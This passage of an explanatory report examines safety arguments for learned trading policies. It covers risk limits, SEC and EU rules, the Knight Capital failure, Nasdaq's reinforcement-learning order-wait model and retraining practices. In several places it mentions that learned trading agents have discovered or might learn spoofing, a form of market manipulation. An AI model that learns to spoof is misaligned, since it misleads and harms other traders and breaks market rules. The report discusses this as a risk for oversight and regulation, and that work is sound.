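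For the second premise, suppose the simulator predicts that 60% of the agent's limit orders will trade within a minute. The firm places 1,000 small orders on the exchange, and 52% trade within a minute. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 8-point gap, and the simulator is wrong about something that matters. A match would have supported the simulator, but only for orders of that size.

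A firm needs outside help to establish the third premise because it sees only its own orders in detail. An exchange can see which accounts lost money when the agent traded, and a regulator can see this across several exchanges.

No firm can test the fourth premise alone, because its competitors won't share their policies. An exchange or a central bank could run a shared simulation to which each firm submits a policy that the others can't inspect. The result would be out of date as soon as any firm retrained its policy, so the fourth premise will probably remain the weakest of the five.

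The fifth is the easiest to check, but also the easiest to take for granted. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart*, a column for pension funds and other investors, suggests asking fund managers what their AI agents can do, who watches them and whether the kill switch works. The column is about agents built on language models, but the questions also apply to a learned trading policy. The best evidence that the kill switch works is the date it was last tested in a drill.

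### What each limit stops

Suppose a faulty market maker buys 1,000 shares at the ask and immediately sells them at the bid, losing two cents a share, and does this five times a second. It loses 100 dollars a second, or 360,000 dollars an hour. Limits on position, price and order rate might all fail to stop it, because its position never exceeds 1,000 shares, its prices match the market, and it sends only ten orders a second. A loss limit of 10,000 dollars would stop it after 100 seconds.

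| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | A holding that keeps growing | Losses on completed trades |
| Price limit | Orders far from the market price | Too many orders at ordinary prices |
| Order-rate limit | A program stuck in a loop | A few orders that are much too large |
| Loss limit | Steady losses | Harm to other traders, and a price jump that goes straight past the limit |
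| Staged roll-out | Faults that appear within days and at small size | Rare events, and price impact at full size |
| Human override | Slow problems that a person can recognise | Anything faster than a person |
| The firm's kill switch | All further orders from the policy | The position it leaves behind |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall across the whole market | Trouble in a few stocks |

In a staged roll-out, the firm starts with a few stocks and small orders, and adds more if nothing goes wrong. A trial of a few weeks is a good way to find programming mistakes, but it will probably not include a market crash, so it can easily miss the losses that would ruin the firm.

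Human override is slow, and Breeden said in June 2026 that relying on a person to approve every action of an AI agent is unlikely to be realistic. It can also be hard to judge when to intervene. In the 2024 speech about "Val" and "Flo", Hall described a network whose signal flips from buying to heavy selling after a tiny change in prices, where a person can hardly tell whether the new signal is an error or reflects something important. Staff therefore need a rule, agreed in advance, for when to stop the policy even if they do not understand what it is doing. Hall concluded that a trading algorithm must have both internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch.

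A kill switch stops new orders and usually cancels pending ones. If the agent holds 10,000 shares when it is stopped, somebody still has to sell them, perhaps in a falling market. For an execution agent, the firm can fall back on finishing the order on an even schedule, but a market maker has no fallback that simple.

Limits that protect one firm can also hurt the market. If prices fall and ten market makers reach their loss limits at the same time, their offers all disappear at once, causing the loss of liquidity described in the previous section. The fourth premise would then fail for everyone even though the fifth held for the firm.

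### What the rules require

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that send orders to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against a firm that broke the rule, explains the main duties:

- The firm must have automatic controls that block an order if it would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
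- The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.
- The firm must describe its controls in writing and review at least once a year whether they work.
- The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

These duties are the same whether a person, a fixed program or a neural network chose the order, so the rule is easy to apply to learned policies. But it mostly covers the fifth premise. A firm could comply in full without knowing how its policy behaves in a crash, provided the controls would stop the resulting orders.

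The EU standard, RTS 6, has applied since 2018 and covers the earlier premises in more detail. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must run the tests for unintended behaviour and disorder mentioned in the section on manipulation, and check that the algorithm keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must test away from the live market, then release the algorithm with preset limits on things like the number of instruments, the size and number of orders, and its positions. The firm also needs a kill function that can cancel all its waiting orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. It must assess its systems every year.

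RTS 6 requires a staged roll-out and evidence on the first three premises. It does less to establish the fourth, because each firm tests only its own algorithm. Its wording also predates widespread interest in learned policies. A firm that retrains a network every week changes only the network's weights, not the program's code, and it isn't obvious when that becomes a substantial update.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

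Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, followed fixed rules and learned nothing. According to the SEC, this is how it failed:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. The function counted the shares it had traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete.
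2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. It did not retest Power Peg, which no longer knew when to stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal for switching on Power Peg. A technician forgot one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server. Power Peg began to trade and did not stop.

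The router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares. It lost over $460 million. The trades also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't act on them. Once trading began, the router kept sending orders while engineers looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

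The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of two million dollars. Knight's positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would probably have ended the episode within a few seconds. But the limit was not connected to any system that could block an order. The main monitoring tool relied on a person to watch it and remember the limits, which the screen didn't show.

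The first premise may well have been true of the new code, which handled its orders correctly on seven servers. The second was false because the eighth server was running software that nobody had tested in its current form, and this caused the error. The fifth was also false, which turned the error into a loss of $460 million.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to find this out. In October 2011, it accidentally used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In its compliance review, Knight listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid 12 million dollars to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

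### What learning would change

A firm can also forget to update a server when it installs a learned policy, and the mistake may be harder to notice. Suppose engineers change the inventory input from shares to lots of 100, retrain the network, and leave the old network on one server. When the firm holds 1,000 shares, the old network now receives 10 and treats the number as 10 shares. It then places orders that would be sensible for a much smaller inventory, and it produces no error message.

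Diagnosis is also harder with a learned policy. Knight's engineers were looking for faulty code that they could have deleted, whereas a badly trained network has no faulty line to find. A firm running a learned policy therefore has even stronger reason than Knight had to stop trading first and investigate afterwards. Going back to the previous version is itself a change, so the firm should test it before it needs it.

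The SEC suggested one control that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it. This works just as well for a learned execution agent, because the agent should never sell more than its client asked. A market maker has no such total, so the firm has to decide what counts as too much trading, and a fault that stays below that level could go on for a long time.

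The fifth premise changes much less when the policy is learned. A limit that blocks the next order at two million dollars works the same way whether the order came from old code or a neural network. If a firm can afford only one improvement, a reliable automatic stop is probably worth more than a better explanation of the network.

### Switches for the whole market

Prices can collapse even when every firm is within its own limits, so exchanges have circuit breakers. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, it stops until the next day. A pause gives people time to find out what is happening and decide whether to buy, but traders who see a halt coming have a reason to sell before it.

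A circuit breaker triggered by an index wouldn't have helped with Knight Capital, whose orders pushed some stocks up and others down. Such a breaker also reacts only to price, so it stops both the traders causing a fall and those who would have bought.

The Bank of England is considering whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question for research, not as a plan. Seers (2026) reported that this was a change of position, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

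A switch that stopped only AI trading would have to identify within seconds which orders to stop. Somebody would also need the authority to use it before the cause was clear. The hardest problem may be that some of the agents it stopped would be market makers. If learning agents supplied most of the offers to buy, switching them off while prices were falling would remove the orders that were slowing the fall. Stopping all trading would avoid that problem, but circuit breakers can already do that.

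The Bank's simulations of herding, described in the previous section, could help here, and could also test whether agents' rewards can include public objectives, which would put part of the fourth premise into training. However, the project cited in Breeden's speech studies agents based on language models. Those agents may herd because they read the same news in the same way, while policies trained on order books may herd because they react to the same price moves. A safeguard that works for one may therefore not work for the other.

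### A learned policy inside an exchange

In the best-documented use of reinforcement learning in a live market, the agent sets how long certain orders on Nasdaq have to wait and doesn't buy or sell anything itself.

The orders, called Midpoint Extended Life Orders (M-ELOs), are hidden from other traders and can trade at the mid-price only after a short holding period. The wait protects patient investors from trading just before the price moves against them, but if it is too long, they miss trades they wanted. Nasdaq set the wait at half a second in 2018 and cut it to ten milliseconds in 2020. It then trained a model to vary the wait with market conditions.

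The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023) describes the model, which is based on a double deep Q-network (see the first section). Every 30 seconds, for each stock, the model looks at 142 inputs, such as the spread and how much the best prices have varied. It then leaves the wait unchanged, or raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds. The wait starts each day at 1.25 milliseconds and must stay between 0.25 and 2.5. In training, Nasdaq rewarded the model for a higher fill rate (more orders trading) and for lower mark-outs, which measure how far the price moves against a trader after the trade.

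A separate mechanism can overrule the model. Whenever the best prices change, it measures how much the mid-price has varied over the last three seconds. If the variation exceeds a threshold, the mechanism raises the wait to 12 milliseconds for at least three quarters of a second. The threshold is set so that about 1% of the previous day would have counted as unstable. The model couldn't react this quickly itself, because it needs five decisions, and so at least two minutes, to go from its shortest wait to its longest. The wait also defaults to 12 milliseconds if the model's signal fails to arrive.

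This design makes each of the five premises easier to support than it would be for a market maker:

| Premise | Nasdaq's model | A learned market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Stays within limits in tests | Only ten possible waits in normal conditions | Many small choices can add up to a large inventory |
| Tests resemble the live market | The model places no orders, so it has no direct price impact | Its own orders move the price |
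| Obeys conduct rules | It can't spoof, but might favour some customers | It might learn to spoof |
| Acceptable beside other learners | It does not compete for profit | It competes with other learners directly |
| Outside limits contain the rest | A fixed wait is always available and leaves nothing to clean up | Stopping it leaves a position |

A tester can see roughly the worst that the model could do in each half-minute by replaying a day ten times, once with each possible wait. With five actions and about 780 decisions a day, the model could follow an astronomical number of paths, but the tester doesn't need to try them all or understand the network, because what happens to an order depends almost entirely on the wait in force at the time. The replays would still leave out how traders might change their behaviour in response.

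Having few actions doesn't by itself make a policy safe. Spooner and Savani's market maker also had ten actions, and Byrd's agent needed only a few to discover spoofing. Nasdaq's model is easier to call safe because the effects of its choices hardly accumulate. A poorly chosen wait at 10:00 has little effect on what happens at 10:05, whereas a bad purchase made then may still be losing money at noon.

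The most persistent critic, R. T. Leuchtkafer, objected that Nasdaq would be exercising discretion over its customers' orders, which brokers do but exchanges may not. The same order in the same market conditions could get a different wait in August than in May because the model had changed in between. The SEC accepted that the model's details were "for most intents and purposes, not readily intelligible" and that nobody could precisely predict its waits. It approved the model anyway, largely because Nasdaq had stated exactly what the model could change, how often and by how much. This is a useful precedent for a safety argument because the SEC could rely on those limits without an explanation of how the network worked.

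Leuchtkafer also questioned Nasdaq's test for bias, which covered the firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity. Nasdaq then checked the remaining firms and reported that each would have had the same or a better fill rate. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the evidence, since the objection led Nasdaq to improve it.

In Nasdaq's simulations, the model raised fill rates by 20.3% and lowered mark-outs by 11.4% compared with a fixed wait of ten milliseconds. Nasdaq adds these together to get a "combined" improvement of 31.7%, which means little because the two percentages measure different things. The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The waits the model can normally choose are at most 2.5 milliseconds, so part of the higher fill rate could come from waiting less. A comparison with a fixed wait of, say, 1.25 milliseconds would better show how much the learning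 adds.

Nasdaq finished introducing the model in the second quarter of 2024. Its chief executive, Adena Friedman, then reported 20% more volume and a 20% better fill rate, according to *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024). The fill rate is close to what the simulations predicted, which is some evidence for the second premise. But Friedman's figures don't include mark-outs, which would show whether investors are getting worse protection in exchange for the extra trades.

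### What else is in use

Banks also sell learned execution services. In 2020, Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden, which is based on deep reinforcement learning. A bank doesn't have to publish anything like Nasdaq's filing for such a product, so outsiders know far less about its inputs, permitted actions and limits. Clients can compare their trading costs with those of other services, but they learn little from this about the last three premises.

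Almazora (2026) reports in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that major US banks are now using AI agents in trading and treasury. These agents are successors to chatbots, and those used in a trading department do not necessarily have permission to place orders. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

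St. Clair (2026) reports that in November 2026 human traders thought agentic traders were still "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Only the first reason concerns safety, since the second would apply even to a perfectly safe agent. The traders also have an obvious interest in holding this view, because agents could replace them.

Hall's understanding in 2024 was that some firms were using deep learning to look for trading signals, then building those signals into simpler, more predictable algorithms. This narrows what the learned part can do, much as Nasdaq's five actions do. If the network only supplies a forecast between −1 and 1, and a fixed rule turns that into an order for at most 200 shares, testers can try the whole range of forecasts. The firm gives up any gain from letting the network choose the orders itself. Hall also argued that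 a manager who picks a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any harm that comes from the difference, which gives managers a reason to check how large that gain is.

### Frozen or still learning

A firm can freeze a policy before release or let it keep learning from live trades. Nasdaq takes a middle course and keeps its model fixed during market hours, so the same inputs in the same stock should lead to the same decision from one day to the next between updates. Once a week, outside market hours, Nasdaq retrains the model on recent data and uses the new version only if it does better than the old one. It keeps a copy of every version for the SEC.

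If a policy is frozen after testing, the policy that trades is the one that was tested. But the market keeps changing, so trading conditions gradually become less like the test conditions. Competitors may also learn to exploit a policy that never adapts.

A policy that learns while it trades can adapt, but the evidence for the first, third and fourth premises then applies only to an earlier version of it. Only the outside limits stay the same. The policy may also need to explore with real money. Hall warned of catastrophic forgetting, where new training completely overwrites what a network had learned. After a calm year, an agent might have lost everything it had learned about trading in a crash, even though its recent results would look excellent.

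Retraining between releases lets the firm test each version, but every release is another chance for error. If each new version has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 4% with four releases and 41% with weekly releases. Weekly releases would also require a firm with eight servers to install the policy 416 times a year, and Knight's trouble began with one missed installation.

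If a new version of a trading policy only has to beat its predecessor on recent data, it can pass by doing better on ordinary days even if it does worse on rare ones. A firm could guard against this by requiring every version to pass a test on a fixed set of difficult days.

Small changes between versions can also add up. Nasdaq alerts traders before a release if it expects fill rates or mark-outs to change by 10% or more from the previous version. Ten successive increases of 5% would compound to 63% without triggering an alert, although the trend should show up in Nasdaq's monthly statistics. Comparing each version with the one the regulator originally approved, as well as with its predecessor, would catch this earlier.

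The SEC allows Nasdaq to change its model's weights every week without approval, but Nasdaq needs approval to change the inputs, the permitted actions, the range of waiting times or how often the model may act. This division is reasonable for a model that can only adjust a waiting time between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, because the approved range determines most of what can happen. In a learned market maker, the weights determine when it buys, how much it holds and whether its orders mislead anyone. If a regulator applied the same rules to a learned market maker, almost everything that matters for safety could change without the regulator's approval.
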